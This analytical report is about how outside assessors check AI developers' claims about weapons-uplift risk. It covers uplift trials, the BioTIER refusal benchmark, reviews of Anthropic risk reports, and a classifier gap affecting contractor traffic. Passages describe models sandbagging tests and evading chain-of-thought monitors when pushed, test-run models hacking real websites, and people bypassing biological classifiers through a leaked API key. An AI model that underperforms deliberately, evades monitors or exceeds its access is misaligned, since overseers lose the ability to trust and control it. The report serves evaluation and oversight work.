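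Evaluators can also find faults in a test by reading the transcripts. In one OpenAI test, the model had to identify the working proteins among five candidates without being told how many worked. Some checkpoints inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that there was only one. OpenAI noticed this in the transcripts and has since retired the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on it, but the clue might have raised the score of a model that did well.

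The results of human testing depend on what the testers try. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra in a secure environment. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge looking for dangerous ideas, and concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. This is useful evidence about unskilled users who are just starting. But OpenAI's Critical threshold also covers help for experts, who would ask more precise questions and build on the model's best answers. Judging whether a model reaches that threshold therefore requires longer sessions with more demanding prompts.

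Limited time with the models constrains all of this work. The 22 hours with GPT-5.5 work out to about seven per expert, split between two checkpoints and several fields. SecureBio had a week between receiving the updated variants of GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, which left little time to design new attacks on the repair. SecureBio promises to say publicly when it considers its access insufficient. Assessors could also help readers by listing the tests they would have run with another two weeks.

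### Models that recognise tests

A model may be able to tell that it is taking a test, since a hard multiple-choice virology question looks like an exam. It could then deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and appear less capable than it is. It could also refuse more often than it would with an ordinary user, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Awareness doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour, but OpenAI has also found that its monitors could miss such a change. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade them, the model could underperform in tests without being detected. The monitors work partly by reading the model's chain of thought, and GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The experiment shows that the model can deliberately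 underperform when told to, but it doesn't show that the model does so without being told.

Mowshowitz worried that GPT-6.2 Astra might have been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on biology tests. Its high virology score makes it unlikely that it was holding back on all of them. But the scores alone aren't enough to determine why it did worse than its predecessor on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. Changes in training are a more ordinary explanation than sandbagging. Testing the railfree variant can't rule sandbagging in or out, because a model that never refuses could still give a wrong answer on purpose.

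Assessors can check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, by asking the same questions in an exam and in an ordinary conversation about laboratory work. A model that does much better in conversation may be sandbagging in the exam. The conversational questions might also be easier, so the assessor should give both versions to an older model that shows little awareness of being tested. If only the newer model does better in conversation, sandbagging becomes a more plausible explanation. Fine-tuning is another check, since it may bring out knowledge that the model had withheld.

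These checks take longer than a six-day assessment allows. They matter most when a low score is the main reason for a verdict. A high score is easier to interpret because correct answers show the minimum knowledge a model has, provided it had not seen the questions before.

### Measuring refusals with BioTIER

A test of safeguards has to measure mistakes in both directions. A model that refuses every question about biology is safe but useless to a medical student, and one that answers everything helps the student and the attacker alike. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe SecureBio's benchmark for this balance. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt passed three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three sets:

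- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts about the most dangerous information, which a model should refuse to give any general user. Only specially vetted biosecurity testers might need access.
- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern has 149 prompts about research that someone could misuse. A model should refuse these for the general public but can answer them for verified scientists.
- Related Biology has 144 harmless prompts, which a model should always answer. Some of them come close to dangerous subjects, to test whether the model can tell the difference.

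SecureBio gives a model each prompt ten times, without tools or follow-up questions. If the developer's filter blocks the request, that counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models vote on whether the answer contains the specific information requested. An answer that contains it counts as a failure to refuse, even if it is incomplete or comes with warnings. An answer with only general background counts as a refusal. This rule deals well with the incomplete refusals in the GPT-5.5 assessment, because a polite refusal followed by the requested information would count as a failure to refuse.

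Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) adds repeated runs of newer models in October and November. The results below come from these two sources and the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment. The "high-risk" column combines the first two sets of prompts.

| Model | High-risk prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
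| Claude Opus 5.5, early November | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | About 80% | 97% to 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after its limited release | 66% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | About 98% or more |

The models that most reliably refused high-risk prompts also refused more harmless ones, mostly those close to dangerous subjects. This trade-off isn't fixed, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for high-risk prompts rose by 28 percentage points between May and July, while it answered harmless prompts about as often as before.

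A model can also score well overall and still be weak on one theme. Four Claude models each refused about 94% to 96% of the high-risk prompts, but a single theme accounted for 42% to 45% of their failures. They answered up to 83% of the prompts in that theme, and most of the 52 models answered all the prompts in it. An attacker who needed only that information would have met little resistance from models near the top of the ranking. SecureBio does not name the theme publicly, but an assessor can tell the developer what it is.

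BioTIER scores also go out of date. GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% of high-risk prompts in May and 52.3% on 2 July, under the same prompts and grading. Grok 4.20 fell by 12 points over the same period. Of the four models that SecureBio retested, only Claude Opus 4.8 stayed level. In the autumn, the share of harmless prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7% in a week, while its refusals of dangerous ones barely changed. SecureBio traced the autumn changes to the blocks that developers place around their models, so a launch-day result needs a date, and the model needs regular retesting.

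The scores also depend on which safeguards are on. SecureBio found that the GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused fewer high-risk prompts than GPT-5.4. But OpenAI had turned the classifiers off for the checkpoint, while GPT-5.4's score was measured with them on, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave after release.

BioTIER measures whether a model gives out information, not whether the information is correct or how much uplift it provides. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which another developer reports its model's results, notes that the benchmark applies one particular policy for general users. A developer with a different view of legitimate research could reasonably disagree with some of the expected refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists planned tests of jailbreaks and prompts in other languages. For now, a high score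 shows that a model refuses direct requests, but a determined attacker would soon try other methods.

### A common standard for safeguards

Developers have no agreed way to decide whether their safeguards are good enough. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes seven recommendations under four principles. Under the first principle, developers would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and how often their safeguards block harmless requests. They would also report how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when that happens. BioTIER could supply the refusal rates and the breakdown by risk type, while a railfree variant could help show what the model can do once its safeguards fail.

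The second principle is that each major way a developer offers the model should be judged separately. A report on GPT-6.2 Astra would have to give separate refusal rates for the production configurations and for any version with the classifiers off, and name the customers or services each rate applies to.

Under the third principle, developers would specify in advance how they will strengthen safeguards as models offer more uplift, even within the same capability tier. This would close a gap in the current thresholds. OpenAI has rated a series of increasingly capable models High, but readers can't tell from that rating alone whether the safeguards have kept up. Developers would also explain how they reassess their safeguards after new findings, such as a fall in a BioTIER score.

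The last principle protects legitimate research by giving vetted scientists access to more of the model's abilities. If a developer lets the model refuse fewer of these scientists' requests, it should add other oversight to compensate.

GovAI also outlines "safeguard levels" that would combine several kinds of evidence into a judgment about which attackers a deployment could withstand. These would be easier to use than a dozen separate scores. But if strong classifiers could make up for missing refusals, the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra might have received a good rating in its production form. A minimum standard for each layer of safeguards would prevent that.

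The framework is still preliminary, and GovAI acknowledges that today's evaluations mostly concern safeguards in the model. They do not cover access controls or monitoring after release. An assessor can test refusals by sending prompts, but to test monitoring, it must find out whether the developer notices suspicious use and how staff respond. With the agreement of a few senior people at the company, the assessor could pose as a suspicious customer and measure how long the developer takes to respond. To check how the developer vets trusted customers, the assessor would need to see the company's records or submit test applications under false identities.

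### Thinner coverage of chemistry

Almost all of these tests concern biology. BioTIER includes some toxins, but SecureBio has only announced plans to extend it to chemical, radiological and nuclear subjects. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra's "Biological and Chemical" capabilities together, but the headings for the High and Critical tests in that section of the system card mention only biological capabilities.

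Good results in biology don't guarantee good results in chemistry. A model could reliably refuse dangerous virology questions and still answer dangerous chemistry questions, since developers may train the two sets of refusals on different examples and use separate classifiers for them. Knowing how to grow cells is also little help in making a chemical, so the Virology Capabilities Test can't replace a test of practical chemistry.

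An assessor with expertise only in biology should write "not tested" in the chemical part of its report. To fill the gap, chemists could build a counterpart to BioTIER, with dangerous requests, research questions for verified users and harmless questions on similar subjects. They could then test a version of the model without guardrails on practical chemistry and give experienced chemists the same test for comparison. Until then, a joint rating for chemical and biological weapons will usually rest on much more outside evidence for biology than for chemistry.

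## Reviewing non-public evidence and asking follow-up questions

Testing a model doesn't show how its developer weighed the results. To check that, an assessor has to read the developer's unpublished evidence, such as transcripts and experts' individual ratings, and question the people who reached the verdict. SecureBio has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in this way. METR has reviewed parts of several, but its reviews covered automated research and sabotage by AI systems, not weapons.

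### SecureBio's review of a risk report

SecureBio had access to non-public data behind Anthropic's conclusion and received answers to follow-up questions. An assessor with both can publish its own view of the risk, even if the data has to stay secret.

Anthropic published its first company-wide risk report in February 2026, according to The Next Web, and the next in August, so SecureBio's review concerns one of those two. The February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and the August report added Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger internal model. Neither covered Mythos 5.1, which came out after the August report's cutoff date, so SecureBio did not check the verdict that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 as part of this review. A review of the August report would, however, have covered that model's immediate predecessor.

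To judge the value of such a review, readers need to know which version of the report the assessor read, what other material the assessor received, which questions the developer answered and what the developer changed afterwards. A biosecurity assessor could copy METR's method of documenting these details.

### How METR documents a review

In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic showed METR all the text it had redacted from the public version of its report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic finished the main draft of the report on 20 August, then edited it further, partly in response to reviewers' comments.

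Edits like these suggest that a review was useful, but they complicate publishing it, because a criticism may no longer apply to the text the public sees. If the assessor drops the criticism for that reason, readers will think the developer's reasoning was sound from the start.

In May 2026, METR published two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. The original review covers the section as METR first received it, and the updated review accounts for changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommends that readers use the original. It also promised another update if Anthropic's published changes affected METR's opinion.

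The original review is also more useful for judging Anthropic's other verdicts. Most of them get no outside review before publication, so readers need to know how well Anthropic reasons without a reviewer's help.

Despite the planned changes, METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field.

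The updated review summarizes Anthropic's case before assessing it. The same order would suit a verdict on weapons uplift. The assessor would first list each claim the verdict depends on, such as the claim that the model's mistakes would stop a team without an expert, along with the evidence for it. Anthropic could correct any misunderstandings at that stage, and the assessor would ask follow-up questions about claims that had no evidence listed.

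Each of METR's two reviews has an appendix that describes the review process and the differences between the versions. For a weapons review, the appendix could also list what the assessor requested and whether the developer provided it. An entry such as "all chemistry transcripts: requested, not provided" would help readers judge the conclusion without revealing anything dangerous.

METR's reviews also differ in depth. For its review of the section on automated research, METR had non-public documents and answers to more than two dozen questions. For its October review, it worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call this review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic had agreed the terms before it announced employee-like access for METR. It could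 have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

### What the withheld examples changed

Even in this lightweight review, examples in the internal version of the report that Anthropic had withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

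The public evidence was mixed. Anthropic uses AI models to look for bad behaviour in its own staff's sessions with Claude, and its researchers read about 50 of the most worrying sessions a week. Mowshowitz noted that a second filter cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but that in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. A reader with a fairly low opinion of the monitoring based on this evidence could still have thought better of it than METR did after seeing the examples.

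METR had reached the opposite conclusion in March, when it judged that five redacted passages in the report on Opus 4.6 would have added little to the public's understanding. A reader can't tell whether a redaction is harmless or hides the best evidence against the verdict, but an assessor who has read the full text can say which it is without revealing the content. For a weapons verdict, the assessor might write that the withheld transcripts make the model look more capable than the public summary does. That disclosure wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but it would change readers' confidence in the verdict.

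Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

An assessor who agrees with a verdict should explain why, because some reasons may stop being true sooner than others. If the risk is low because the model isn't capable enough, the next model may change that. This applies to the CB-2 verdict for Mythos 5.1, which depends on the model's poor judgment and weak ideas. The case for low CB-1 risk depends much more on safeguards, so it can fail without a new model if a safeguard stops working.

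### What follow-up questions can establish

A developer's answer is stronger evidence when the assessor can check it against a record that staff made at the time for a purpose other than satisfying the assessor. The table lists five kinds of question and the records that could support the answers.

| Subject of the question | Record that could back the answer | What the record can establish | What it leaves open |
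|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer ran a test | Logs of each attempt, with the model version, settings and limits | Whether the published description is accurate | Whether a better set-up would have raised the score |
| Whether the developer omitted results | A list of every test started on every checkpoint, including unfinished ones | Whether a result is missing from the system card | Tests that staff discussed but never started |
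| Whether redactions hide contrary evidence | The full text, and the documents behind it | Whether the missing passages weaken the verdict | Evidence that nobody put in the report |
| How experts disagreed | Each expert's rating and notes from before any group discussion | How far apart they were, and why | Which of them was right |
| Why the developer judged a threshold uncrossed | Dated drafts of the decision and of the threshold's wording | The reasons staff gave at the time, and what they knew when they gave them | Whether those reasons are good ones |

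Questions about how a test was run are the easiest to settle. The Mythos 5.1 card gives two accounts of which version the experts and automated tests used, and an assessor could find out which is correct from the logs. Such questions will come up more often for models used only inside the company. Mowshowitz noted that when Anthropic reviews a model before using it internally, most or all of the evidence comes from older checkpoints. An assessor would need to ask how much the model had changed since then.

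Omissions are harder to find, because the assessor doesn't know what to ask for. Anthropic cited uplift trials in the conclusions of the Mythos 5.1 card without giving figures from any trial with a comparison group. An assessor could ask whether there was such a trial, but it would be better to ask for the full list of tests, which would also reveal results the assessor had no reason to suspect. The list should include abandoned tests, in case staff stopped one after seeing worrying early results.

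As an unusual check on its redactions and omissions, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to its internal chat, documents and code, and asked it whether the August report's section on misalignment misrepresented, left out or over-redacted anything. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes. Its review described the section as candid and largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also criticised Anthropic for redacting all of one of the incidents most informative about the model's alignment, when a more abstract account would have been safe to publish. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

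A Claude model's review of its developer's claims about Claude models is not independent, as Mythos 5 pointed out. But the exercise shows how much an assessor can learn by comparing a report with the records behind it. An outside assessor could have a model run a similar search using the assessor's own questions, then check the model's findings against the source documents. A search of weapons evidence would have to stay inside the developer's secure systems.

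The Mythos 5 review also disclosed that senior Anthropic staff had disagreed about raising the company's rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, which readers could not have known from the new rating alone. In a weapons assessment, the assessor should ask for the ratings that experts gave before they met, because people often move towards the view of the most senior or most confident person in a meeting. The assessor could then interview the experts who gave the highest and lowest ratings. For example, if the chemist who gave Mythos 5.1 a rating of 0 tried different tasks from the colleagues who compared it with a knowledgeable specialist, their ratings may not conflict.

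Questions about thresholds are the hardest to settle. For example, Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold before the August report. The earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" people who wanted to build novel weapons. The new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but holds that they don't meet the new threshold, so an assessor should ask whether any model would have crossed the old one.

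Anthropic could have good reasons for the change. Mowshowitz thinks a model replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that route. A team that already has an expert might get a lot of help from a model that could never replace one. He also expects that if a model seems harmless but technically crosses a threshold, developers will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it.

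Dated drafts could show whether Anthropic settled on the new wording before or after it had the test results for the models concerned. If it did so before, the results can't have prompted the change. If it did so after, an assessor would want to see the argument staff made for the change. Test results can legitimately show that a threshold is badly worded, but they also give a company a motive to conclude that it is.

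### Records and bare assurances

An answer can be false because the person giving it is lying or mistaken. Assessors tend to worry about lies, and an assurance from a named employee offers some protection against them, since a lie on the record could later damage both the employee and the company. It offers no protection against honest mistakes, because an employee who wrongly believes that a filter covers all traffic will confirm this every time they are asked.

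Records help with both problems if the assessor chooses which ones to see. Suppose a developer has 40 red-teaming transcripts and offers the assessor five. Those five show only that some sessions went as the developer described. If the assessor instead picks ten at random and adds the sessions with the highest uplift ratings, it gets a fair idea of a normal session and sees the strongest evidence against the verdict.

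Even a complete log covers only what the logging system received. A classifier log with no flagged requests could mean that nobody sent a dangerous request, or that the requests never reached the classifier. To tell the difference, the assessor needs a second record from a different system, such as a count of the answers the model produced.

An assessor should also tell readers which kind of answer it received. METR's two dozen answers would be stronger evidence if most came with documents than if most were a sentence in an email. The process appendix could mark each answer as "records seen", "explained by the staff who did the work" or "assurance only". If the verdict depends on a claim supported only by an assurance, the assessor should say so where it states the verdict.

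### The gap in Anthropic's classifiers

In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a failure that shows an honest assurance can be unreliable. Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate their answers, and it uses the results in training. Its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms these contractors used from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the classifiers, until April 2026.

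About 50,000 people had this access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges over the eleven months. The Next Web reports that most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the people with basic training described in CB-1. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

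The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic never reached any of Anthropic's review systems. Nothing in the classifier records showed that anything was missing. Anthropic could reconstruct what had happened only from the raw transcripts.

Anthropic published its February report while the gap was open, and now says the report did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. In August, it corrected its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. Its rating of misalignment risk also rose from very low to low, but that was a separate change.

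Contractors were also involved in a second failure. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for using models directly, and had used it for work outside their assignments. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

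Anthropic responded quickly, but it learned of the problem from an outsider. Mowshowitz describes another failure that Anthropic noticed only during a large review of old records, which it began because of events at OpenAI. In 141,006 test runs, models had internet access that Anthropic had not intended, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. An assessor could ask any developer how it learned of its last ten safeguard failures. If the developer learned of most of them through outside tips or by chance, its own monitoring probably misses others.

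### What Anthropic found in the transcripts

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises in which the contractors' job was to ask for dangerous things. The remaining 62 had neither explanation.

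Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is reasonably good evidence that contractors did not openly misuse the models on a large scale, but weaker evidence about a careful attacker. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a red-teaming role would have given such a person the access they needed. An attacker in that role would have left transcripts among the 378, and staff read fewer than one in twelve of those.

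If only one of the 378 was real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8% chance of including it. If five were, the sample would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time. Reading the other 348 would have been little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

Reading the transcripts might still not have been enough, because red-teamers are supposed to make dangerous requests and an attacker's transcript would look much the same. An assessor could ask for the vendors' records of who was assigned which task and when, then look for people who asked about weapons outside their assigned hours or went much further than the task required.

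The length of the conversations also provides only limited reassurance. Each contractor averaged about 2,700 exchanges over the period, so someone could have spread a project over many short conversations, none of which looked serious by itself. The assessor should therefore ask whether Anthropic grouped the transcripts by person before searching them.

Another question is how often Sonnet 5 misses harmful content. Anthropic could measure this by hiding known harmful transcripts among ordinary ones and counting how many the model flags. If it flagged 90% of them, it would have a 10% chance of missing a single harmful transcript and a 1% chance of missing both of two, assuming the misses were independent. They might not be, because an attacker who used unfamiliar terms or harmless-sounding questions would probably do so every time. Specialists should write some of the hidden transcripts in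 that style.

Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other similar problems exist. An assessor could follow up by asking for a list of every way people can access a model and, for each, the date someone last confirmed that the classifiers were working.

### Whether a review could have exposed the gap

A reviewer with the full February report would not have found the gap there, because Anthropic's staff had not thought of the platforms when they wrote it. The report's section on universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of request, would have drawn attention elsewhere. A reviewer could have spent weeks checking that evidence and learned nothing about the contractors, who didn't need a jailbreak.

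Other documents might have helped. Anthropic must have had contracts with its vendors, and a reviewer who checked a list of everyone with access to the models against the list of safeguards could have noticed that the safeguards left out the contractors. But the reviewer would have had to ask for both lists, and data vendor contracts are not an obvious request in a review about biological weapons.

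If reviewers had asked the simplest question, whether the classifiers ran on all traffic from outside the company, staff who believed this would have said yes. Asking which users were exempt would probably have failed too, because Anthropic had exempted the contractors by accident and they would not have been on any list of approved exemptions.

A few questions about the mechanism could have exposed the gap. The reviewer could have asked how anyone can turn the classifiers off, learned of a setting for internal use, and then asked to see which traffic carried that setting in the previous week. The answer would have included the contractors' conversations, unless the missing logs hid those as well. These questions are easier to think of for someone who already knows about the gap, but "how can this be turned off?" is a sensible question about any safeguard.

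Comparing totals depends less on luck. The reviewer asks how many exchanges the models handled in a week, according to the systems that run the models or store the transcripts, and how many the classifiers examined. The contractors generated about 400,000 exchanges a day on average, so the two totals should have differed by nearly three million a week. Some of the difference might have been innocent, such as staff using the models for safety research, but Anthropic would have had to account for all of it.

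If a full count is impractical, the reviewer can take a random sample of exchanges and check whether each one has a classifier record. The smaller the share of traffic the gap affects, the larger the sample must be. If contractors accounted for 1 in 1,000 exchanges, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of theirs. If they accounted for 1 in 10,000, the sample would need to be 30,000. Software can check that many in minutes, but the sample has to come from the raw transcripts or the model's own output, because a sample from the classifier log would have missed the gap regardless of its size.

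Direct access could have exposed the gap fastest, because an assessor with a contractor's account could have sent a message that the classifiers should block and seen the model answer it. But the assessor would first have had to think of checking the feedback platforms. Direct testing therefore has to start with a full list of routes to the model, preferably drawn from billing, account or network records, since staff may forget some of them.

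None of these checks requires expertise in biology. A team reviewing the case for low CB-1 risk needs a biosecurity specialist to judge whether a transcript would help an attacker, but it also needs someone like an engineer or a financial auditor, who is more likely to think of reconciling two sets of totals.

If SecureBio reviewed the February report before the gap closed in April, requesting the right records could have exposed the failure while contractors still had unfiltered access. The Next Web's account does not credit an outside reviewer with discovering the failure. Any agreement by SecureBio with the February rating would have applied only to the routes Anthropic had described, and Anthropic has since withdrawn that rating.

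If SecureBio reviewed the August report, Anthropic had by then already found and described the gap. SecureBio's useful work would have been to check the transcript search, starting with the 348 red-teaming conversations that staff had not read, and to ask what evidence Anthropic had that no other route was still open.

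## Judging weapons uplift from the evidence

An assessor who has confirmed every number in a system card against the records can still disagree with the verdict, because the verdict uses test results to judge what an attacker could do with the model. In cybersecurity, testers can check this fairly directly by letting a model attack a copy of a network and seeing whether it gets in. They can't run the equivalent test for chemical or biological weapons, which would require making a weapon with the model's help and seeing whether it works. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls biological capability risk harder to observe and measure than cyber risk, and its threshold less well defined.

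Each biological test therefore represents only part of an attack. To draw conclusions about a whole attack, a developer has to assume that the test resembles the real difficulties, that an attacker could get as much help from the model as the testers did, and that a plan that looks sound in writing would work in the laboratory.

Judging the risk also requires estimates that no test can supply. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August risk report put the chance that any one threat actor would attempt a novel weapon at 1% to 10%. It put the chance that an attempt would produce something much worse than COVID-19 at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use or accidentally release it at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per actor. For ten such actors, the range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which are the lowest and highest figures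 he quotes.

Only the chance of success depends directly on what the model can do. Without changing that estimate, an assessor could change the answer fortyfold by adjusting the other two within Anthropic's own ranges. Mowshowitz thinks both are too low, especially for states that expect to succeed.

### Benchmarks and agent tasks

Ho and Berg (2025) examined the tests of eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. They argued that a low benchmark score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. By June 2025, models were already scoring close to full marks on most public benchmarks, so those benchmarks could no longer provide evidence of low risk.

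The quality of the questions also matters. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the common benchmarks because it covers practical problems virologists run into. In another common test, the model has to find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. A real attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it isn't clear what skill the test measures.

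Expert virologists average only about 22% on the virology test, so a high score evidently isn't necessary for doing virology, and GPT-5.5's much higher score doesn't mean that it is better at growing viruses than they are. The result supports the narrower claim that someone who is stuck could get better advice from the model than from most colleagues. That is uplift, but its size depends on how often an attacker would get stuck for lack of advice.

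When a model does well on every automated test, the developer has to rely on slower evidence from people. *Parv Mahajan's Shortform* criticised Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5 on this point. It argued that a model that exceeds the risk levels on all the automated tests may well exceed them on the others too, and that the developer should run those tests instead of guessing. The high scores don't prove Mahajan right about the model's abilities, but they remove the usual excuse for skipping the expensive tests.

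Agent tasks require one fewer assumption because the model does the work instead of answering questions about it. If a model can complete a piece of biological design by itself, the user's lack of skill no longer matters for that piece. These tasks give strong evidence about work that is done entirely on a computer and can be checked by software. The evidence is weaker when somebody would have to build the design, since a good computer score is only a prediction that it will work.

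### Trials on paper and on screen

Uplift trials come closest to measuring uplift itself, but each covers only one task and one kind of user, and the results depend heavily on the task. Two trials from February 2026 reached very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on problems they solved on a computer, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory.

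The table lists these alongside an early OpenAI trial (summarised in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026), a 2025 Anthropic trial, and a recent trial from the developer Reflection.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 100 | Written questions about creating a biological threat | Internet only | At most a mild gain in accuracy, not significant |
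| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Very few | A plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Internet only | Scores 2.53 times as high |
| Zhang and colleagues, several 2025 models | 57 | Eight sets of computer-based biology tasks | Internet only | Accuracy 4.16 times as high |
| Hong and colleagues, several 2025 models | 153 | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Internet only | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
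| *Beam Model Technical Report*, November 2026 | 20 | Planning | Another model, Kimi K3 | No significant difference |

Anthropic's 2025 trial is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how an assessor could confirm a number without accepting the conclusion drawn from it. The group with only the internet averaged 25%, and the group with the model scored 2.53 times as high, or about 63%. Anthropic had said that a fivefold uplift would mean significant additional risk, but Ho and Berg pointed out that five times 25% is 125%. If scores were capped at 100%, no model could have reached that threshold. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores or the marking scheme, so readers couldn't tell whether there was a cap.

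Ratios like these are also hard to compare between trials because they depend on the starting point. The participants with Claude Opus 4 gained 38 percentage points, which would have been an uplift of 4.8 times from a starting point of 10%. So the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found doesn't necessarily mean that their models helped more than Anthropic's did.

Zhang and colleagues recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds who could program. The ten answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, with models on one task and without them on the next. The 47 usually did one long programming task each, with or without models. The 95% confidence interval for the overall uplift was 2.63 to 6.87 times. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models outscored the experts.

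The result is too large to be explained by chance, but there are several reasons not to conclude that novices become experts. Six of the eight sets of tasks relied on the same ten people. Some participants had experience testing or prompting language models. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that people were not using the models as effectively as they could. It also suggests that much of the uplift came from novices copying the models' answers, since someone who understands nothing can get full marks on a test question that way.

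Anthropic set a more demanding standard in a trial with Claude Mythos Preview, in which participants planned a catastrophic biological attack. According to *CB Threat Models*, no participant produced a plan that graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out. Whether any plan meets both criteria is a better test than whether the average score rose, because a plan that is 80% right still fails.

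Reflection's trial of its open-weight model Beam is the newest in the table and the weakest evidence. Ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. With groups that small, a trial has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average person in one group outscores about nine in ten people in the other. The difference between the groups was not significant, but it could still be sizeable. The trial also measured only what Beam adds for someone who already has Kimi K3. That is relevant to whether Reflection should release Beam, but it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with having none.

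### In the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and received goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

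The five tasks used a harmless virus and together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four participants with access to models did so, as did five without access.

On individual tasks the models seemed to help a little. In growing cells, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Participants with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

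This was the largest trial of its kind, but so few participants in either group finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% for the same groups. The result makes a very large effect from 2025 models unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

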